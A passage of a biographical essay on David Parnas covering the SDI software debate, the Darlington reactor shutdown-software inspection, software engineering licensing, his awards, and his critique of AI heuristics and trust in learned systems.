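The panel's remaining members met for 17 days that summer. Two of them, the computer scientists Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, debated Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a prominent critic of the uses of computers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that autumn. According to Bowyer's summary in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum said that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. Seitz answered that feasibility depended heavily on the system's architecture, the way its parts are arranged, and Cohen suggested that the software's size might even be an asset.

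The panel published its full answer in December as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It conceded to Parnas that the software would contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system short of war, and that neither artificial intelligence, automatic programming nor proofs would be sufficient alone. It also judged that the contractors' designs it had reviewed were not feasible, because the contractors had settled the weapons and sensors first and treated software as something to add later. The panel nevertheless concluded that suitable software would be achievable in the next several years if SDIO chose a different architecture.

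The contractors had followed the Fletcher report's ideal of a system in which every part has all the relevant information. The panel proposed a hierarchy more like an army's. Small groups of satellites would share sensor readings, choose their own targets, and send only summaries upward. Some groups would fire at the same missile, but preliminary simulations suggested that this would require only about 20 percent more shots in the boost phase, the few minutes while a missile's engines are burning. Engineers could then test one group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel pointed out that planners already reason this way about offensive missiles: if a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they expect about 80 percent of such missiles to do so in a war.

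At Stanford, Richard Lipton, another panel member and a former student of Parnas, took the idea further. He wanted autonomous platforms with no central battle management, running software from different suppliers, one of which could even be the KGB.

Parnas answered that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it. The problem was so hard that the platforms would have to pool all their information, which would bring the interactions back. He also questioned whether the layers of a defense would fail independently. If three layers each stopped 90 percent of the 9,000 or so warheads the Soviets then had, nine would get through if the failures were independent (9,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but 900 would if the same trick fooled all three layers.

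The loosely coordinated design is the best reply anyone gave to Parnas, because it changes the system to make part of the missing test possible. But some of the software problem remains. The Eastport Study Group still wanted coordination in midcourse, to stop too many warheads from converging on one area, and admitted that this would be hard to test except by simulation. It also recommended research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. If they do, that undermines the case for using several suppliers. And testing a satellite group against decoys that Americans have thought of gives little evidence of how it would handle the decoys that the Soviets have built.

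The two sides also judged SDI by different standards. The panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, only to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed. McCarthy likewise wrote in his drafts that a deterrent need not be perfect. Parnas judged SDI by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. His argument is very strong against that promise, because a few failures would mean destroyed cities. It is weaker against a defense meant only to complicate an attack, though his warning about how the Soviets would respond still applies. When Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, wrote to *Science* in 1986, Cohen and Seitz replied in *Star Wars Software* (1986) that national policy had not been part of the panel's job.

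### What has changed since 1985

Some of Parnas's reasons are now dated. In 2009 researchers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, as well as large programs from plain-English requests, which is much closer to real automatic programming than Parnas thought likely. Faster computers can also simulate far more battles.

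A proof of correctness would not supply the missing specification. Suppose the software classifies an object as a decoy if it cools faster than a heavy warhead would. A proof could show that the program applies this rule correctly. If the enemy then put small heaters in the decoys, the program would mistake them for warheads and the defense would waste shots on them, even though the proof was still valid. Simulation has the same weakness, because the people who write the simulated attack have to guess what the enemy will do. The Eastport panel wanted "red teams" to invent attacks. These teams would catch some bad guesses, but no one could know how many were left.

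Whether a missile defense can be tested in real use depends on the kind of attack it is meant to stop. A system against short-range rockets can be used often, so its engineers can correct it between attacks, but a shield against thousands of warheads has to work in its first real battle, however good its programmers are.

### Professional responsibility

In his letter to SDIO, Parnas predicted that it would easily find experts to contradict him, because SDI offered them money and enjoyable puzzles. He wrote that he liked both and knew how hard they were to resist. In the last essay, he observed that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software and that all its members stood to profit if the program continued. This may explain why people kept quiet, but it doesn't refute the Eastport design. Likewise, McCarthy's remark that critics were serving a cause doesn't refute their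 arguments.

People had told Parnas that they knew the software was impossible but wanted SDI to continue because it might pay for good research. He asked whether that was honest toward the public, which was paying because it had been promised a defense. In 1985 he left the moral question open and argued that the Pentagon was bad at choosing research anyway. He soon became more outspoken. *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI") (Parnas, 1987) presented his refusal as a matter of professional responsibility. An English essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (Parnas, 1988), followed.

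In his 1987 interview with Peace Magazine, Parnas said that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory". He was surprised that he had not lost all his military contracts, but he no longer wanted any from the United States. He was not a pacifist. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he could imagine working on precise weapons that spared civilians. SDI, he said, had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself". SDI seems to have changed his politics, so it is hard to believe that his politics had produced his technical verdict.

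### Later missile defense

The United States never built the system that Reagan described. Thirty-three years after the resignation, Denning, a columnist for Communications of the ACM, asked Parnas whether existing missile defenses proved him wrong. Parnas replied, "Not at all!" SDI's advocates had promised a defense within six years that would stop sophisticated missiles designed to evade it. The defenses in use, he said, were unreliable even against unsophisticated rockets, and nobody had trusted them enough to dismantle intercontinental missiles.

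His remark about unsophisticated rockets now looks too harsh. Israeli and American defenses shot down most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024 and June 2025. But Iran fired hundreds of missiles with conventional warheads, and a defense against such attacks can let some through and still be well worth having. Its engineers can also learn from each attack. No defense has faced a large nuclear strike, so Parnas's main claim remains untested. The United States has kept its nuclear missiles, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new shield for the whole country, since named Golden Dome, whose planned weapons again include interceptors in orbit.

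## Safety, teaching, honours and artificial intelligence, 1986–2026

In 1986 Parnas moved from Victoria to Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, and in 1991 to McMaster University in Hamilton. He went on leave in 2002 to direct a software quality laboratory at the University of Limerick in Ireland, and he is now professor emeritus at McMaster and Limerick. After SDI he also worked in the peace movement. He was president of Science for Peace, a Canadian group of academics, from 1990 to 1993, and deputy chairman of the Canadian Pugwash Group, part of an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, from 1991 to 1993.

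Parnas had explained in his SDI essays why nobody could trust the software that SDI would need. In 1987, a regulator asked him how to decide whether to trust a program that already existed.

### The shutdown software at Darlington

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent systems for shutting it down in an emergency. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant in which software decided when to shut down the reactor. The programs were small. The first system's had 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembly language, according to *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993).

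In 1982 the Atomic Energy Control Board, then Canada's nuclear regulator, had told the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to using computers. By 1987 its staff could not tell from the documents whether the software did what it should, so the board hired Parnas. He reported that the software was not good enough for a safety system and recommended rewriting it with information hiding. Ontario Hydro and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), refused. They had modeled the code on the circuits of an older station, it had a good record, and they thought a rewrite might introduce new errors. Harlan Mills, whose rules for structured programming Parnas had adopted for the A-7E, confirmed his findings in 1988, but by then a rewrite would have badly delayed the station. In January 1989 Parnas suggested keeping the code and inspecting it mathematically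 instead.

The inspection relied on the fact that a piece of code defines a mathematical function. If you know the values of the variables before it runs, you can work out their values afterwards. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe how the work was divided among three groups. The first wrote tables of what each system had to do, in the style of the A-7E requirements document. The second worked from the code and wrote a table for each subroutine, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs. The third, which was independent of the second, compared the tables, analyzed every difference and presented the results to the regulator.

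Here is an invented example. A system must turn on a shutdown signal when a pressure P reaches 100, turn it off when P falls to 95, and leave it alone in between so that it does not flicker. The programmer writes:

```
D = P - 100
IF D > 0  THEN SIGNAL = ON
IF D < -5 THEN SIGNAL = OFF
```

The comparison looks like this:

| Pressure | Signal required | Signal from the code |
|---|---|---|
| above 100 | on | on |
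| exactly 100 | on | unchanged |
| between 95 and 100 | unchanged | unchanged |
| exactly 95 | off | unchanged |
| below 95 | off | off |

The variable D has disappeared because it was only a step in the calculation. The tables differ in two rows. Leaving the signal on at exactly 95 is safe, but the reactor should shut down when its pressure rises to exactly 100 and stays there, and it does not. Tests at 99 and 101 would not have revealed this error.

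### What the inspection cost and found

The inspection began in August 1989, and in February 1990 the regulator licensed the first reactor for full power. Craigen and colleagues estimated that the work took 35 person-years. The analysts worked by hand, using Microsoft Excel to draw the tables, and the specifications, code and proofs filled 25 three-inch binders for each system.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. According to Craigen and colleagues, the shutdown computers cost about 16 million Canadian dollars, including about $4 million for verification. Kelly, an engineer who worked on the inspection, puts the cost at more than $18 million in his talk *Parnas Tables* and, a few slides later, at upwards of $30 million. His calculation for the first figure, "60 X 60 X 52 X 100", seems to mean 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That is at least twice as many people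 as Craigen and colleagues report at the busiest point. Their figure of $4 million is more plausible for the inspection alone, since it comes to about $114,000 per person-year. The delay cost more, because Ontario Hydro paid $20 million a month in interest and the license came at least two or three months late, though Parnas pointed out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings.

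People who took part also disagree about what the inspection found. Parnas said it found a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the developers had changed the code in a few places for safety reasons. Ontario Hydro and AECL said they knew of no safety-related problem, and Kelly wrote that the money had bought "no increase in safety". He also objected that the method ignored the compiler and timing, either of which could make a correct program misbehave.

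There is no good evidence that the inspection prevented an accident, but it gave the regulator a reason to believe that the code was safe. The regulator had not been able to tell before, and the thorough search found few serious errors. Testing had not provided the same assurance. When Parnas visited the station and asked to see the results of one test, he found a discrepancy. The staff were checking the results by hand and were several months behind.

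Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher whom Ontario Hydro had hired, used a different method, fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with a disaster and work backwards to whatever in the code could cause it. The analysis found no error that could cause a disaster, but it led to 42 changes. Much later, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, Leveson wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If the reactor in the example needs to shut down at 90, both columns of the table are wrong, and making them agree will not correct the error.

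The regulator accepted the software only for the time being and ordered a redesign. This time the developers used information hiding, with separate modules for the hardware, as in the A-7E. They checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which was easier than comparing the code directly with the requirements. The regulator then picked one slice of the system and examined it in detail. Parnas was a consultant throughout. The A-7E program never entered service, so Darlington is better evidence that information hiding can work in a real system with strict demands. Wassyng and colleagues say that the method has "stood the test of time", but Wassyng had worked on the original inspection, and they do not measure how much cheaper later changes became.

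This is consistent with what Parnas had said about SDI. Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that systematically comparing software with its requirements makes it usable in many safety-critical applications. The Darlington programs were short and had one job, engineers could describe in equations what happens when a pipe breaks, and nobody was trying to fool the sensors. Kurt Asmis, who had been a director at the regulator, took up Parnas's point that software lacks continuity. He also wrote in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that programmers working independently tend to make related mistakes, a question the SDI panel had left to further research.

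### Educating and licensing software engineers

Most of the people who worked on the Darlington software had engineering degrees, but those who wrote the first two versions had little training in software. Parnas was at least as worried about computer science graduates who could program but had never learned to build a product for other people.

In his interview with Denning, Parnas recalled that universities had responded to the NATO conferences by adding a single one-semester course called "Software Engineering". When he had to teach it and asked what to cover, he was told, "Dave, you are an engineer—you figure it out." Departments later added courses on compilers, databases and testing, which he thought reflected the teachers' interests. The courses rarely covered interface design or how to keep a system working when something fails. He wanted software engineering to be professional education,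 like medicine or law. In his view, it differs from computer science as mechanical engineering differs from physics, because a physicist learns to add to knowledge and an engineer learns to use it to make reliable products.

He was able to try this at McMaster. The program he designed belonged to the engineering faculty and shared no courses with the existing computer science program. Students took the same first year as all other engineering students before choosing software. Canada's engineering accreditation board approved the program, along with programs at two other universities, in the year the first McMaster students graduated. After the usual examinations in law and ethics, graduates could become licensed professional engineers, as Parnas is in Ontario. He says that students and employers liked the program. In 2017 he and seven colleagues listed 12 things that a graduate should be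 able to do, leaving each university to decide what to teach.

Many computer scientists opposed licensing. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society in the field, decided that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. Critics of licensing within the ACM argued that there was no settled body of knowledge to examine people on, that the general engineering examinations tested subjects most programmers never use, and that a license would give the public false confidence. Parnas disagreed with the first argument, writing in his *Curriculum Vitae* that the body of knowledge now existed but that a suitable system of education and licensing was missing.

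Darlington offers evidence for both sides of the licensing debate. In the 1980s there was no agreed standard for safety-critical software, which is partly why the Darlington dispute lasted so long. By the mid-1990s the Canadian nuclear industry had written one, so a standard was possible at least in a narrow field. But engineering degrees had not prevented the original problems, which suggests that what people study matters more than the license. Licensing has made little progress in the United States, where the national council of licensing boards introduced a software engineering examination in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 for lack of candidates.

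Parnas also thought that professors were neglecting their duty to read the work of the researchers they judged. In "Stop the Numbers Game" (2007) he attacked judging researchers by how many papers they publish. He told Denning that on many committees he had found that most members had not read any of the candidate's papers. Twice, colleagues complained when he began to discuss the faults in papers he had read, because referees had already approved them. He lost patience when a computer program did a committee's work by counting papers and computing a score. He objected that the referee of a single paper cannot know that its author has published the same results elsewhere under another title. Someone has to read the papers together, which is why universities put experts on the committees.

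### Awards

Parnas's awards mostly recognize work from before 1986. "Designing Software for Ease of Extension and Contraction", the paper on the "uses" relation, won the ACM's best paper award in 1979 and, in 1991, the award for the most influential paper of the 1978 International Conference on Software Engineering. In 1995 the same conference honored the paper he wrote with Paul Clements and David Weiss on the A-7E's module structure. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gave him its Norbert Wiener Award in 1987 for his stand on SDI.

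He is a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada (1992), the ACM (1994) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or IEEE (2009), among others, and a member of the Royal Irish Academy (2006). He has honorary doctorates from ETH Zurich, Louvain, Lugano and the Vienna University of Technology.

Parnas's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1999 "Practical Visionary Award", presented at a symposium in memory of Harlan Mills during that year's software engineering conference. The IEEE Computer Society's profile, *David Lorge Parnas*, does not include that award but lists him as the 1999 winner of the society's Harlan Mills Award, for establishing software engineering as an engineering discipline. These are very probably the same award, since the society first gave its Mills award in 1999 and normally presents it at that conference.

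In 2007 the society gave a special 60th-anniversary award to him and Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first practical stored-program computers. The citation credits Parnas with making the development of large systems manageable through information hiding and with helping to root software development in mathematics.

### Heuristics and artificial intelligence

Parnas's objections to AI changed little over thirty years. *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence* (1988) expanded on his SDI essay and argued that ordinary engineering analysis could solve many of the problems that people were attacking with rules of thumb. He returned to the subject in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which Communications of the ACM published in October 2017, and in a talk in Montreal in June 2018. He thought AI methods would make software even less trustworthy than it already was,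 but he was not afraid that machines would make people superfluous.

Parnas's first complaint about the term "artificial intelligence" was that in more than 50 years he had not heard a scientific definition of it, meaning one based on measurement. The linguist Emily Bender agrees that the name was never precise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls it a marketing term that John McCarthy and his colleagues needed in 1955 to hold together a set of diverse problems and attract a funder. Parnas advised asking what a particular product does and how, because the label might hide either a sound method or a sloppy one.

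The most useful part of his argument is a rule for when to use heuristics. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (2018) told his audience to use them only when the result will be correct even if the heuristic choices are wrong. He gave two such cases. In one, several answers are acceptable and the program uses a heuristic to pick one or decide which to show first. In the other, the heuristic speeds up a search. For example, a program might guess which passage of a maze to try first, then try the others if that fails. A bad guess slows the search, but the program still finds the way out or establishes that there is none. But if a program guesses whether a patient has cancer and has no way to check, a wrong guess gives a wrong diagnosis.

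Programs that learn from data did not satisfy this rule. Parnas warned that they may stop at a solution that is better only than its neighbors, that the data they learn from may be biased or incomplete, and that they may fail in unusual situations. He recalled a box that a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built around 1964 to play a game of matching pennies. It stored its opponent's moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. It beat everyone who didn't know how it worked, but anyone who did could beat it. Parnas thought the most dangerous programs were those that almost always work, because people come to depend on them.

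*Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, in the same journal, contains a letter from a reader, Uri Kartoun, and Parnas's reply. Kartoun proposed an equation to estimate the risk from AI, similar to the astronomer Frank Drake's equation for the number of civilizations in the galaxy. He also attributed to Parnas the fear that AI would make people superfluous. Parnas replied that he had only reported that fear, and that no formula could reliably predict the risk of something undefined. He was right to correct Kartoun, but his second point is less convincing, because one can estimate the risk of a particular system, such as a self-driving car, without deciding whether to call it AI.

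### What today's systems can do

The article and the talk came out several years before ChatGPT, so they don't show what Parnas thinks of current AI systems. They can still be compared with what has happened since.

Many of his examples are out of date. He wrote that puzzles with distorted letters kept programs out of websites because nobody had solved character recognition. Google had already reported in 2014 that a neural network could read its hardest such puzzles 99.8 percent of the time. He also described a laboratory that could not get a robot to find a tool in a heap, so it had workers hand the robot the tools. Robots can now pick single items out of mixed bins, though changing the problem may still be cheaper.

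Parnas was most wrong about neural networks. He wrote that they could perform simple tasks but nothing that conventional computers could not do. This is true in theory, since they run on conventional computers, but nobody has written a conventional program that can hold a conversation or describe a photograph nearly as well. AI systems have also proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. One of Parnas's own stories helps explain why conventional programs fall short. Early researchers asked people how they told an "8" from a "B", but the rules people gave did not work, because they could do it but could not say how. Parnas took this as a reason to avoid the problem, but it is also a good reason to let a program learn from examples.

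### Whether people can trust them

His argument about trust has held up much better, and it does not depend on the systems being weak. He described a thesis on an AI program that generated parsers, the parts of compilers that work out the structure of source code. Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, disliked the work because nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle. Today, a large language model's developers can report how often it passes a test, but they likewise cannot state in advance which questions it will answer correctly.

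Parnas also tells of examining a thesis in 1967 on a program that answered questions about drawings. He kept finding inputs that made it fail, and Herbert Simon, the supervisor, answered that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". The story is still relevant because chatbots have millions of users, some of whom look for wordings that get around the safeguards.

Parnas's rule also shows where powerful but unreliable systems can be used safely. When an AI system writes a proof and a separate program checks every step, it does not matter how the system found the proof, because the checker will reject it if it is wrong. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) wants to treat AI-written code in the same way, by combining it with formal specifications and proofs. Writing the specification then becomes the hard part. Meyer counts writing instructions for an AI system as requirements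 engineering, one of the toughest parts of the field. At Darlington, an AI system could probably now do much of the comparison that took 35 person-years, but engineers would still have to decide at what pressure the reactor should shut down.

Parnas's rule that "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works" is too strict for some important uses. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so a self-driving car has to rely on a learned program whose answer it cannot fully check. In the SDI debate, Parnas had accepted that people could come to rely on the telephone network because they used it every day. Waymo's driverless taxis have now covered many millions of miles, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same roads. That record is a good reason to trust the cars on those roads, but it is much weaker evidence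 of how they would handle rare situations or deliberate attempts to confuse them.

Parnas ended the Montreal talk with "Fear sloppiness, not power." This made sense for the programs he had in mind, since the worst Dupchak's box could do was lose at pennies. Sloppiness and power are harder to separate when an AI system can send messages, change files and run other programs, because the same careless mistake does more damage. Power can also be dangerous without sloppiness. A surveillance system that recognizes every face correctly would meet its specification, and a government could use it to hunt down its critics. Parnas's question earlier in the same talk, whether the use of this machine, in this situation, is moral, fits that case better.
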